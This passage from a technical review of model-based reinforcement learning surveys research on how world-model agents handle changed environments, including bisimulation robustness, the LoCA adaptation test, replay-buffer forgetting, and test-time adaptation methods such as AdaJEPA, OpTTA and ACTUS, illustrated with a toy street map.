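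If the model were trained on this loss alone and every pair of states satisfied it exactly, the largest distance D between any two states could be at most γD, so D would have to be zero. Every image would then have the same latent state, and the model would be unaffected by color changes but unable to plan. Toso and colleagues therefore added a term that forces the latent states to vary. The term exempts the one direction in which the states vary most, because in DINOv2's features this direction mostly represents the background.

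An and colleagues also guard against collapse when they test models for robustness. They check that a clean image and an altered copy lead to similar predictions. Because a collapsed model would pass this check, they also check that different states still lead to different predictions.

On PointMaze, the bisimulation model gained 3.1% on average, while DINO-WM lost 21.5%. The gain is probably noise, since even the 10.3% improvement in the table amounts to only four episodes. Pretrained features were still important, since the average loss was 29.4% when an encoder trained from scratch replaced DINOv2.

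Toso and colleagues also trained both models on only 1,000 Push-T samples. DINO-WM's success rate fell from 48% with the original background to an average of about 25% under the visual changes, a relative drop of 47.6%. The bisimulation model's fell from 36% to about 33%, a relative drop of 7.8%. The added robustness may reduce performance in familiar conditions, although the gap between the models with the original background was only six episodes out of 50 and could be chance.

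It is less clear why the method works. The new backgrounds appeared only in testing, so the bisimulation loss never compared the same scene against two different backgrounds. The method's robustness may come mostly from its smaller latent state and its ability to discard the direction that represents the background. An experiment that kept those two features but removed the bisimulation loss would help settle this.

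### Do the studies agree about DINO-WM?

Three studies appear to disagree about how robust DINO-WM is. The first version of the study by Maes and colleagues describes it as highly sensitive to its surroundings, and Toso and colleagues conclude that it is not robust to background changes, but Nazirjonov and colleagues find it almost as robust as their best model.

Differences in the baselines and the kinds of change tested explain much of the conflict. The drop from 94% in the first study is mostly due to unfamiliar starting states, as explained above. Toso and colleagues mainly changed backgrounds, and Nazirjonov and colleagues also found background changes difficult for DINO-WM on Push-T. The favorable result on Push-T came from recoloring objects, which Toso and colleagues did not test.

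The amount of training data also differs. DINO-WM's average loss of 47.6% on Push-T comes from a model trained on 1,000 samples, while Nazirjonov and colleagues used 18,500 demonstrations. Overall, the evidence suggests that a well-trained DINO-WM handles new object colors fairly well and new backgrounds less reliably. The size of the background effect is uncertain, because new backgrounds caused almost no loss on the cube task but losses of up to 40% on PointMaze.

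## Learning that one part of the environment has changed

The image-based planners in the previous section had stopped learning before the tests began. Other agents keep learning during use, so they can in principle correct themselves after a change. But they often see only the part that changed. On the toy map, a driver who finds B–G closed learns about that one street but needs to change the decision at A.

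van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, describe what an ideal agent with a world model would do. It would correct its model after every observation and work out its best action again from the corrected model, so one observation could change its choices everywhere. Agents that store the results of earlier planning or experience have a harder time.

### One closed street and the values stored elsewhere

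Suppose entering G earns a reward of 10, and each further move before a reward multiplies it by a discount factor γ of 0.9. The value of a move is the discounted reward that follows if the driver then continues as well as possible. Moving from A to B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because G is one move from B. Moving from A to C is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, because G is two moves from C.

After B–G closes, a driver who goes from A to B has to turn back and take the long way, A-B-A-C-D-G. The reward now comes four moves after the first move, so A-to-B is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56. A-to-C is still worth 8.1, so it is now the better choice.

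An agent that stores these values cannot recalculate them all at once. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) explains the usual learning rule, temporal difference learning. After each move, the agent shifts the move's stored value toward the reward it received plus γ times the best stored value at the place it reached. The effect of a change therefore spreads back through the stored values one move at a time, and only along moves that the agent makes.

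Suppose the agent always takes the move with the highest stored value, and crosses out B-to-G when it sees the closure. The only move left at B is back to A, with a stored value of 8.1. At A, the value of A-to-B is still 9, so the agent drives into the dead end again. This second visit lowers the value of A-to-B to 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and the agent then turns toward C. Its trip takes seven steps, compared with five for an explicit planner that also discovers the closure at B. If each update moves a value only a tenth of the way to its target, the agent enters the dead end eight times before it tries C.

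Dyna, an older design that Jensen also describes, avoids the extra driving by updating stored values from imagined moves. A Dyna agent with a corrected model could rehearse the move from A to B before it returned to A, and enough rehearsal would lower the value to 6.56. But the agent must have a correct model and rehearse the right moves, and both are hard to achieve with neural networks.

### Storing where a policy leads

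The successor representation is a compromise between stored values and a full world model. It stores how often the agent expects to visit each state in the future, and keeps the rewards in a separate list. Let T be the table of probabilities that the current policy's next move leads from one state to another. The successor representation is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The entry for s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ from s, with a visit k moves ahead counting as γᵏ. If the list r gives the reward for entering each state, the value of moving to a state is that state's row of M multiplied by r.

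For the original policy on the toy map, with trips ending at G, the table is:

| From | A | B | C | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a reward of 10 at G, row B gives 9 for the move from A to B, and row C gives 8.1 for the move from A to C. If the delivery moves from G to D, the agent only has to change r. Row B then gives 0 and row C gives 9, so the agent at A turns toward C at once.

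A closed street is different because the error is in M. Row B of M still predicts a visit to G, so A-to-B keeps its value of 9. An agent that learns M directly from experience has to correct it one move at a time, as it would correct stored values. If the agent also stores T, it can replace B-to-G with B-to-A in T and recalculate M. Under the old policy, the driver would then shuttle between A and B forever, so A-to-B gets a value of 0. That is too low, but enough to make the driver choose C. A second recalculation with the new policy gives A-to-B its correct value of 6.56.

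Planning with M can fail even when only the reward moves, because M describes where the old policy goes. If the delivery moves to D, a driver at B finds a value of 0 for both available moves, since the old policy never reached D from A or G. Jensen shows the same failure in a simulation where a large new reward appeared in a place the old policy rarely visited. People also adjust to changed rewards more readily than to changed transitions, which is one reason neuroscientists are interested in this representation.

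### A test that shows the agent only the changed part

van Seijen and colleagues designed the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to measure how far news of a local change spreads. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, T1 and T2. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, and an agent that crosses it can't get out again before the episode ends. The original test has three phases:

1. The agent trains everywhere. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so from most places the best plan is to go to T1.
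2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now always starts inside the boundary around T1, so it sees the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, with T1 still paying 1. The experimenters regularly pause training and start it midway between the goals to see whether it goes to T2.

The LoCA regret is the sum of (1 − fᵢ)Δ over all evaluations, where fᵢ is the share of runs that reach T2 in the i-th evaluation and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. It is zero for an ideal agent, which would head for T2 from the start of the third phase.

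A stored successor representation would probably do badly here even though only a reward changes. After the first phase, the policy leads to T1 from most places, so M contains few expected visits to T2.

On a small grid, methods that ordinarily learned at similar speeds performed differently on the test. The table gives regret in thousands of steps, first for agents that learned the final task from scratch and then for agents that had gone through the first two phases.

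| Method | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, stored values only | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa, stored values only | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Learned model, full replanning | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| The same, with irrelevant details in the state | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Learned model, updating only the current state's value | 10.3 | 1.7 |

Irrelevant details made the full replanner slower than Sarsa from scratch, but its LoCA regret was still zero.

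### MuZero in 2020

van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, the game-playing program from the first section. They used a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak cart has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was at the top and T2 was at the bottom, where the cart had to be almost at rest.

MuZero's LoCA regret was 2,240 steps with its best settings and 6,120 with its worst, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero clearly transferred something useful, because it was slower than Sarsa when learning from scratch (15,210 steps against 12,550). Later studies cite MuZero's result as a failure to adapt, which is correct by the standard of zero regret.

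The experimenters also tried PlaNet, which searches through a learned latent model much like the image-based planners in the previous section. PlaNet couldn't solve the task, probably because reaching a goal took 80 to 120 steps, so they couldn't measure how it adapted.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2 in 2022

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test. They evaluated agents from starting points across the whole environment in every phase, and called an agent adaptive if it came close to the best possible reward in both of the first two phases. The second phase is harder because the agent must change its plans for places it can no longer visit.

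They gave PlaNet and DreamerV2 a task in which a two-jointed arm, seen from above in small images, moves its tip to one of two targets. Both agents learned the first phase well, but neither adapted in the second, whether the experimenters kept the agents' old data or cleared it when the reward changed. When the experimenters kept the old data, both agents still did poorly in the third phase, when they could again reach the whole environment.

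An agent can do worse with a learned model than without one. In a grid-world version, two model-based methods earned less in the second phase than the model-free method Sarsa. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. The model-based methods changed their policies partway and mostly moved back and forth between the goals, earning nothing.

### Old data, deleted data and missing data

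PlaNet and DreamerV2 train their networks on random samples from a replay buffer, a large store of past experience. In the second phase, the buffer contains old samples in which T1 pays 4 and new ones in which it pays 1. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average. If a share f of the T1 samples is old, it predicts

4f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 3f.

Ignoring distance, T1 looks worse than T2 only when the prediction for T1 is below 2, so old samples must make up less than a third of the total. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 for T1 at the end of the second phase, which is what the formula gives if half the samples are out of date.

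Deleting the old data causes the opposite problem. When Wan and colleagues cleared the buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the new reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. The network uses the same weights for every location, so training only on samples from around T1 overwrites what it had learned about other places, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A small buffer has the same effect more gradually, as new samples replace old ones.

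Some of the damage happens before the environment changes. As an agent improves, most of its new experience comes from states along its usual route, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that its predictions for other states then get worse. This doesn't lower the agent's score while the environment stays the same. On the toy map, a trained driver at A would always go to B and stop collecting data about C and D, the intersections it needs after the closure. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* likewise notes that Dreamer relies on exploration to keep its world model from overfitting to the best path.

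A model's predictions can also depend on the old policy. A model that predicts two steps ahead might record that going from A to B leads to G, which is true only if the driver continues from B to G. After the closure, correcting the entry for B does not correct this entry for A. In the grid tests of van Seijen and colleagues, LoCA regret was 1,680 steps for a model that predicted one step ahead, 24,870 for one that predicted two and 34,770 for one that predicted five, even though predicting further ahead made learning from scratch faster.

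MuZero's weakness may lie more in how it uses its model. It trains its stored values only for states it has visited, so in the second phase it would update values only around T1. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains its regret, but neither study isolated the cause in MuZero.

Wan and colleagues got one method to adapt, a version of Dyna that used a linear model and planned from states sampled from memory. Each observation affected the linear model's predictions for only a few similar states. The neural-network version did not adapt with any buffer size they tried.

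### Forgetting only what is nearby

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues proposed a simple fix, the local-forgetting (LoFo) replay buffer. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest sample when it is full. When a new sample arrives in a LoFo buffer and enough stored samples are already close to it, the buffer deletes the oldest of those nearby samples. New samples from T1 therefore replace old samples from T1, while samples from T2 stay in the buffer however old they are.

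To do this, the agent needs to measure how close two states are. Before the main training, it moves at random and trains a small network to give similar codes to states one action apart and dissimilar codes to other states. Two states count as neighbors if the distance between their codes is below a threshold.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 need whole sequences of experience, so deleting single samples would leave gaps. For these agents, the experimenters kept the sequences but blanked out the rewards of the samples that LoFo would have deleted, and trained the reward predictor only on the remaining rewards.

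With LoFo, both agents came close to the best possible reward in the second phase. DreamerV2 predicted about 1 for T1 and kept an accurate prediction for T2. A Dyna agent with neural networks also adapted on both Mountain Car and a small grid. On the grid, LoFo stored about 25,600 samples, or 100 for each of the 256 possible states, while the best ordinary buffer held 1.8 million. Agents with the two largest ordinary buffers briefly came close to the best reward while the mix of old and new samples happened to be right, but then got worse again.

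These tests changed only rewards, and the agent never updated its measure of closeness. A closed street would be harder to handle, because the agent would still treat B and G as neighbors. The arm also needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, which makes planning fairly easy.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) separates the model as well as the data. Its agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward predictor. When it meets an unexpected reward, it clears the old samples for that group and retrains only that predictor. The agent adapted much faster than LoFo. It also adapted when rewards were noisy and when the area around T1 became slippery, which is a change in transitions. However, an agent can't leave that area anyway, so the slipperiness has little effect on the best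 route from elsewhere, which makes it a much easier change than a blocked passage in the middle of a map.

*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) applies a similar idea to tables of rewards and transitions. The learner chooses a separate length of history for each entry, so it can discard old observations of a changed entry and keep those of the others. It is given the times when changes may occur and the largest share of entries that can change, but not which entries changed.

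### What newer agents have and have not shown

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2019 and 2020, and better agents have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published a LoCA test of DreamerV3 or any later agent. Alver and colleagues mention DreamerV3 but took their Dreamer baselines from the 2023 study, which used DreamerV2. The older agents' failures are therefore weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

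In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) tested DreamerV3 on changes that affect a simulated walking robot's whole body, either doubling gravity or halving the strength of the motors. With its full replay buffer, the agent stayed at average returns of 256 and 173. A version that cut the buffer to its latest 10,000 steps when the change occurred reached 459 and 467. An automatic detector based on sudden rises in prediction error also worked in the gravity test, detecting the change within 1,000 frames. But when gravity rose by only 50%, the agent with the full buffer recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded data reached only about 716.

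*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) compared the same two approaches under different patterns of change, with the recent-data limit already in place before the change.

| Change to the walking robot | Return with all data | Return with latest 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently weaker | 177 | 323 |
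| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Motors alternate between weak and normal | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

They also give a formula for how much weight old data deserve. Suppose an agent is estimating a single number from n_old old observations and n_new new ones, each with noise variance σ², and the change has shifted the true number by d. The best weight for the old average is

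(σ²/n_new) / (d² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new).

With 1,000 old observations, 10 new ones and a variance of 1, the best weight for the old data is 99% if the quantity being estimated has not changed and about 1% if it has shifted by 3, as the reward at T1 does. A local change produces both cases in one environment, so no single weight for the whole buffer can be right. Discarding all the old data works for the walking robot because it can collect new data about every movement it needs, but the agent in the second phase of the LoCA test cannot collect all the new data it would need.

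Even an agent with a correct world model may perform poorly. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all its data. The world model could still predict the rewards of an early task almost perfectly, but the policy's return on that task fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the 0.6 that counted as a pass. Retraining the policy inside the frozen world model with Dreamer's usual method did not reliably restore the skill in any of three runs, but training it to copy the best quarter of its own imagined attempts succeeded in all three. These were separate tasks rather than local changes to one environment, but an agent of this kind would also have to retrain its policy after correcting its world model.

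Two other studies examine changes that are closer to local. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a Dreamer-based agent driving a physical model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in the car's dynamics, and about 40,000 to adapt from simulation to the real car. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) describes a maze in which a gate closes on the planned route. An agent with a frozen model kept following the old route and failed. An agent that updated its model locally recovered, but only after the changed gate came into view, and it recovered sooner when it could see farther. A better learning rule would not remove this delay, because the agent has no information about the change until it sees the gate.

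### When it pays to remember a map

A replay buffer usually treats old and recent samples alike. An agent with an explicit memory can record when it made each observation and give older ones less weight. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) tests such a memory on a simple foraging task. Each day an agent starts in the middle of a 15-by-15 grid and looks for food in a corner. Barriers fill 30% of the grid, about 10% of them move overnight, and the agent can see only the four adjacent cells. It estimates its position by counting its moves, and 2% of those moves go wrong.

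The map-based agent stores what it saw in each cell and on which day. It also learns how reliable memories of each age are. If a tenth of the barriers move every night, a barrier seen yesterday has about a 90% chance of still being there. To plan, the agent samples a possible map from these probabilities, searches it for a route, and searches again if it meets an unexpected barrier. When it has no usable plan, it explores the cells it has visited least.

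| Strategy | Average steps to food | Median steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1,965 | 1,200 |
| Follow the smell of food, with random moves when stuck | 200 | 37 |
| Repeat yesterday's path, exploring when it fails | 209 | 155 |
| Follow the smell, exploring when stuck | 99 | 33 |
| Remembered map and planning, exploring when needed | 80 | 35 |
| Perfect map and position | 15.5 | 14 |

On a typical day, the planner did no better than the agents that could smell the direction of the food, which the planner could not do. It outperformed simple smell-following because it avoided very bad days. The benefit of a map is clearer when planning is compared with repeating a remembered path. With no barrier changes and no movement errors, planning took 18 steps on average and repeating the old path took 39, and the gap widened once barriers began to move.

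On larger grids without movement errors, the map-based planner needed up to 30 times fewer steps than the smell-follower. This advantage shrank and eventually reversed as movement errors became more common, because the planner was attaching its memories to the wrong cells. At the 2% error rate, an 80-step trip has about an 80% chance of at least one error. Most of the taxi model's illegal turns also happened because it lost track of its position.

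Madani and colleagues also tried DQN, which uses a neural network to learn the value of each action. On an empty grid, it eventually found a good path, averaging 20 steps over 200 days. With barriers in only 10% of the cells, learning became unstable, and some days took tens of thousands of steps. They tuned DQN only lightly, so these results are weak evidence about what a stronger value-learning agent could do.

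When the food alternated between two corners, a planner with one day of memory took 178 steps on average, and one with two days took 28. When the food appeared at random in any of four corners, even ten days of memory reduced the average only to 129. The smell-follower, which has no memory, took about 160.

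## Correcting a world model while it is in use

Most of the learning agents in the previous section needed thousands of steps to adapt to a change. A planner that searches a learned world model could react sooner, because each of its moves also tests a prediction. If the model predicts that a push will move a block and the next image shows that it has not moved, the planner can learn from the error immediately, without a reward or a label. Test-time adaptation uses such errors to make small updates to a trained model while it is in use.

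### Plan, act, compare, update

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, added these updates to image-based planners of the kind described two sections ago. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. Search for a plan with the current model and carry out its first five actions.
2. Encode the new image and compare the result with the latent state the model predicted.
3. Take one gradient step that reduces this error over the five most recent transitions.
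4. Plan again with the updated model.

If sᵢ is a latent state, aᵢ the action taken there and P the predictor, the error over N transitions is

L = (1/N) Σ ‖P(sᵢ, aᵢ) − sᵢ₊₁‖²,

and the update is w ← w − η∇L, where w stands for the adjustable weights and η for the learning rate. The gradient treats the observed state sᵢ₊₁ as fixed, so the model can't reduce its error by moving the target.

By default, an update changes only the last layer of the predictor and the last stage of the encoder. It adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to a round of planning that takes between 0.24 and 9.5 seconds. After each episode, the planner discards the updates and goes back to the original model.

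How quickly a model can be corrected depends on the learning rate, η. Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts that a command of 1 moves a ball by w = 1, but on a sticky floor the ball moves only 0.5. The squared error is (w − 0.5)², and each update removes a fraction 2η of the gap between w and 0.5. With η = 0.1, 20 updates leave about 1% of the gap. With η = 0.01, they leave 67%, and the episode may end before the model is much better. A high rate can also be a problem, however. Wang and colleagues found that five times the learning rate used in training worked well with one update per round but could overshoot with several.

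### New walls and new physics

In PointMaze, Wang and colleagues tested changes in physics on a familiar maze by cutting the ball's mass to a fifth or applying 20 times as much damping, which slows the ball. To test changes in layout, they generated 30 random mazes on an 8-by-8 grid, trained on 25 of them and tested on the other five, with goals three to five cells from the start.

The table gives success rates in percent over 150 episodes. In each cell, the first figure is for a search that follows gradients through the model to improve the plan, and the second is for the cross-entropy method. Both adapted versions also update the encoder's last stage.

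| Condition | Frozen model | Last predictor layer updated | First predictor layer updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze, normal physics | 82.7 / 84.0 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 84.0 / 84.0 |
| Low mass | 77.3 / 82.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 82.7 |
| High damping | 77.3 / 76.0 | 77.3 / 78.7 | 78.7 / 82.0 |
| New wall layouts | 53.3 / 49.3 | 66.0 / 55.3 | 78.7 / 70.7 |

With new walls, the frozen model reaches the goal about half the time. Updating the first predictor layer raises the success rate by 25 points with one search method and 21 with the other, which turns roughly half of the failures into successes. The default update adds 13 and 6 points, and the 6-point gain could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues think the first layer works better because it is closest to the state and action inputs, so correcting it can change the model's prediction of what a move will do near a wall.

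In *Sandwich-Residuals*, Soni, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) reran the released models on new layouts for 250 episodes, using the cross-entropy method. The success rate was 45.6% with the model frozen, 53.6% when they updated the last layer and 62.8% when they updated the first layer. Their method freezes the whole model and trains small correction modules before and after the predictor. It reached 63.2% while adjusting 99,520 weights instead of 9.93 million. The amount of computation doesn't fall in proportion, because the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen predictor.

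The initial physics changes left little for the updates to repair, so Soni and colleagues also tried more severe ones. Increasing damping fiftyfold cut the frozen model's success rate from 80.8% to 46.4%, and the three kinds of update raised it to between 52.0% and 66.0%. With a ball ten times as dense, the frozen model's success rate was 38.0%, and no update raised it above 42.8%. Such a ball may move too slowly to arrive in time, which could have been checked by running a planner with the true physics.

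### What the maze test leaves out

The layout test is the closest of these experiments to a closed street, but it is probably easier for two reasons. Each test maze was entirely new, so the model had no old route through it to unlearn. The camera also showed every wall before the ball moved, whereas the driver in the toy town may learn of the closure only at B. Neither group closed one passage in a maze the model had already learned.

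A frozen model can do better than this on new layouts. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) introduced this kind of test and found that a planner with a learned dynamics model coped with new mazes after training on as few as five. Methods without a dynamics model failed on the new mazes, although every method reached 100% success on a single fixed layout. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) used 25 training mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. With the model frozen, an ordinary planner reached every goal 5 to 8 cells away but only 44% of those 13 to 16 cells away. A planner that first picked intermediate goals and then the moves between them reached 83% of the distant goals. The training and search settings in these papers differ too much from AdaJEPA's for a direct comparison, but part of AdaJEPA's gain may come from repairing a weak starting model.

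*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) fitted a measure of distance to the goal on one two-room layout, then changed only the wall's position, by six units, and the doorway's, by eight. Without further learning, the fitted measure's ranking of positions matched the ranking by true walking distance more closely than the raw latent distance did in all 16 combinations of new layout and goal. The experiment tested only the distance measure, so it doesn't show how often an agent would reach the goal.

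A world model can also learn a new maze without gradient steps. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) studies models that store their observations of a maze in memory states while their weights stay fixed.

### Blur, noise and red blocks

Wang and colleagues also tested Push-T with corrupted or recolored images. Updates helped clearly with blur, noise and darkening, and much less when the block or the anchor turned red. The rerun by Soni and colleagues gives these success rates, in percent:

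| Images | Frozen model | Last predictor layer updated | First predictor layer updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.0 | 75.6 | 82.4 |
| Blur | 50.4 | 69.2 | 82.8 |
| Speckled noise | 55.6 | 70.4 | 83.2 |
| Red agent | 50.0 | 62.4 | 74.0 |
| Red anchor | 29.6 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| Red block | 14.0 | 11.2 | 10.0 |

Updating the first layer adds 20 points even without corruption, which means that much of the improvement in the other rows is not a response to the corruption. But the updates also remove the effect of blur, which lowers the frozen model's score by 12 points and leaves the updated model's unchanged.

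Every version fails with the red block. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses color to tell the block from the anchor. If the encoder confuses the two, the observed latent state is wrong, and the update trains the predictor to match it.

Updating the model during use helps more with new shapes. Updating the first layer raised success on a square block it had never seen from 22.4% to 44.4%. Each push gives the model new data about how the unfamiliar shape moves.

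Updates can also make up for a shortage of training data. On shapes seen in training, models trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape succeeded 60.8% of the time with updates, compared with 43.5% for frozen models trained on 16,000 recordings of one shape.

### Why accurate predictions may not be enough

An agent can miss a shortcut because its old route still works, as with the unlocked door in the first section. Its predictions about that route stay correct, so updates don't change the model. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) argue in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* that updating a model only to improve its predictions has this weakness in general. The agent's data cover only the actions it chose, so a model can fit them well and still be wrong about the actions that would reach the goal.

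Their method, optimistic test-time adaptation (OpTTA), adds a second term to the error:

L = L_pred + α L_plan.

L_plan is the average predicted distance from the goal over the 200 candidate plans in the last round of the search. The search reduces this distance by changing the actions, while the update holds the actions fixed and changes the predictor. The method adjusts the weight α so that the planning term's gradient is √(k/30) times as large as the prediction term's at replanning step k, where k is at most 30. The pull toward optimistic predictions therefore starts at zero and grows during the episode.

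The argument for biasing a world model toward optimism is that the agent tests optimistic errors by acting on them. The plan either works or produces data that correct the model, whereas an agent may never discover that it was too pessimistic about an action it doesn't try. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the planning term on darkened Push-T images, success fell to 32.7%, compared with 44.7% for prediction-only updates. The bias can still seem like a mistake because a search already tends to favor plans that the model is wrongly optimistic about, and the argument assumes that a failed attempt does little harm.

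They tested three world models: LeWM, DINO-WM and a model trained with "temporal straightening", the type that Wang and colleagues mainly used. The changes covered seven image corruptions, new colors, new shapes, and altered mass and damping, but no new wall layouts. The table gives percentage success rates when only the predictor's last layer changes.

| World model and test | Frozen | Prediction only | OpTTA |
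|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, Push-T, corrupted images | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| LeWM, robot arm reaching, corrupted images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| LeWM, two-room navigation, corrupted images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| Straightening, Push-T, corrupted images | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, corrupted images | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Straightening, Push-T, new colors | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Straightening, new block shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
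| Straightening, maze with new physics | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

On average, OpTTA gains 13.5 points over the frozen model, and prediction-only updates gain 6.9. When the encoder changes too, the gains are 13.5 and 7.5 points.

Much of OpTTA's advantage over prediction-only updates may depend on which layer is updated. On the darkened Push-T images, OpTTA led by 31 points (76.0% against 44.7%) when both methods updated the last predictor layer, but by only 4 (72.7% against 68.7%) when they updated the first. Soni and colleagues found that prediction-only updates worked better in the first layer on most tasks, though slightly worse on the reaching task. The main comparison therefore probably uses a weak version of prediction-only updating.

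OpTTA adds little computing time for compact models. A round of planning and updating takes 163 milliseconds with LeWM, compared with 141 for prediction-only updates. With DINO-WM, the time rises from 3.0 to 5.2 seconds, or to 3.3 if the planning term uses only the 30 best candidates.

### Estimating the change as a few numbers

If a motor fault only rotates every command by 20 degrees, a single angle describes it, and changing millions of weights is an indirect way to correct it. Li and colleagues keep the model frozen and estimate the fault directly. Their method, ACTUS, assumes that a fixed transformation distorts the agent's commands. For movement in a plane, the transformation has four parameters: a rotation, an overall gain, a difference in gain between the two axes, and a shear. For movement in three dimensions, they use three gains and three rotations.

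For each of these numbers, the frozen model can calculate how a small distortion would move its prediction. Let J be this set of directions, r the observed latent state minus the predicted one, and Σ the covariance of the model's errors in normal operation. Each transition gives a score and a measure of how informative it is:

s = JᵀΣ⁻¹r and F = JᵀΣ⁻¹J.

Suppose a rotation of one degree would move the prediction by (2, 0), the ordinary errors have variance 1 in each direction, and r is (0.6, 1.0). Then s is 1.2, F is 4, and the estimated rotation is s/F = 0.3 degrees. The error of 1.0 in the second direction does not affect the estimate because no rotation could have caused it.

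To detect a fault, ACTUS sums s and F over many transitions to get S and F_total, then calculates the statistic SᵀF_total⁻¹S. In the example, each identical transition adds 0.36, so the statistic passes 3.84, the usual 5% threshold for one parameter, after 11 transitions. Li and colleagues raise the threshold to allow for the model's own persistent errors, which they measure in normal runs. After an alarm, the planner immediately replans and applies the inverse of the estimated distortion to its commands.

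They divide the success that remains lost after the correction into three parts:

- Some corrected commands exceed the robot's limits. If the motors deliver half of what the planner asks for, a move of 0.8 needs a command of 1.6, but the maximum is 1.
- The agent acts on uncorrected plans until the alarm.
- The estimate of the distortion is slightly wrong.

On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the success rate was 52.0% without a fault and 37.8% with one. A planner given the true distortion from the start reached 46.7%, so the command limits account for about 5 points of the loss. A planner given the true distortion one block of actions later reached 44.0%. ACTUS, which estimates the distortion, reached 43.2%, so its estimation error lowered success by only about 0.8 points. On Push-T, the fault cut success from 87.3% to 65.0%, and ACTUS raised it back to 86.2%.

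Under these faults, prediction-only updates and OpTTA scored 62.7% and 60.0% on Push-T, both below the frozen model. The comparison favors ACTUS because every fault came from the family it assumes. ACTUS also pooled data from 50 episodes running in parallel with the same fault, so an alarm after "one block" uses 50 blocks of data. A single robot got 86% of the possible gain within 16 episodes. The episodes were also short for the rival methods, at 12 blocks instead of up to 30 rounds of replanning.

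A test on a real robot arm is more persuasive. Li and colleagues offset the base joint by 10 degrees, which the joint sensors could not detect. ACTUS estimated the offset at 10.1 degrees using the wrist camera. Correcting for it reduced the typical reaching error from 36–38 millimeters to 3.0–5.5 millimeters, which is about how much the arm's position varies when it repeats a movement.

ACTUS cannot correct for a change such as a closed street, because the closure is not a rotation or scaling of the commands. It can still flag the change from the prediction error that its few parameters leave unexplained. It cannot detect distortions smaller than the normal variation between sessions, however many episodes it pools, unless it has fault-free data from the same session.

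### Keeping or discarding what the agent learned

The tests in this section let the agent continue after a mistake. A ball that hits a wall stays in the maze, and the planner gets another 20 or 30 attempts. If an agent's first error ends the episode, it can't use the correction in that episode, and if it resets its model afterward, it will make the same error next time. On the toy map, such an agent would drive into the closed street on every trip.

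Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead kept the updates for 500 episodes in *JEPA-TTT*. They tested eight changes in how actions work, such as turning every command in Push-T by 90 degrees, and scored each task from 0 to 1. The frozen model averaged 0.267, AdaJEPA's procedure averaged 0.297, and keeping the updates averaged 0.678 at best. In a control with equal numbers of updates, keeping them gave 0.729 and resetting after each episode gave 0.289, so a single episode was usually too short to learn these changes.

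Lasting updates can also damage parts of the model that were accurate. When Zhang and colleagues ran 500 episodes with no change in the dynamics, the best score on the reaching task fell from 0.9995 to 0.952, although it rose on Push-T from 0.268 to 0.360. Even updates that last one episode can do harm, as they did in the two-room task that Mete and colleagues used. The replay buffer in JEPA-TTT starts empty and holds only data from after the change, so it does not help the model retain the old dynamics. Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when those dynamics return, as when a closed street reopens.

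## Trained policies that depend on incidental features, in games and in robots

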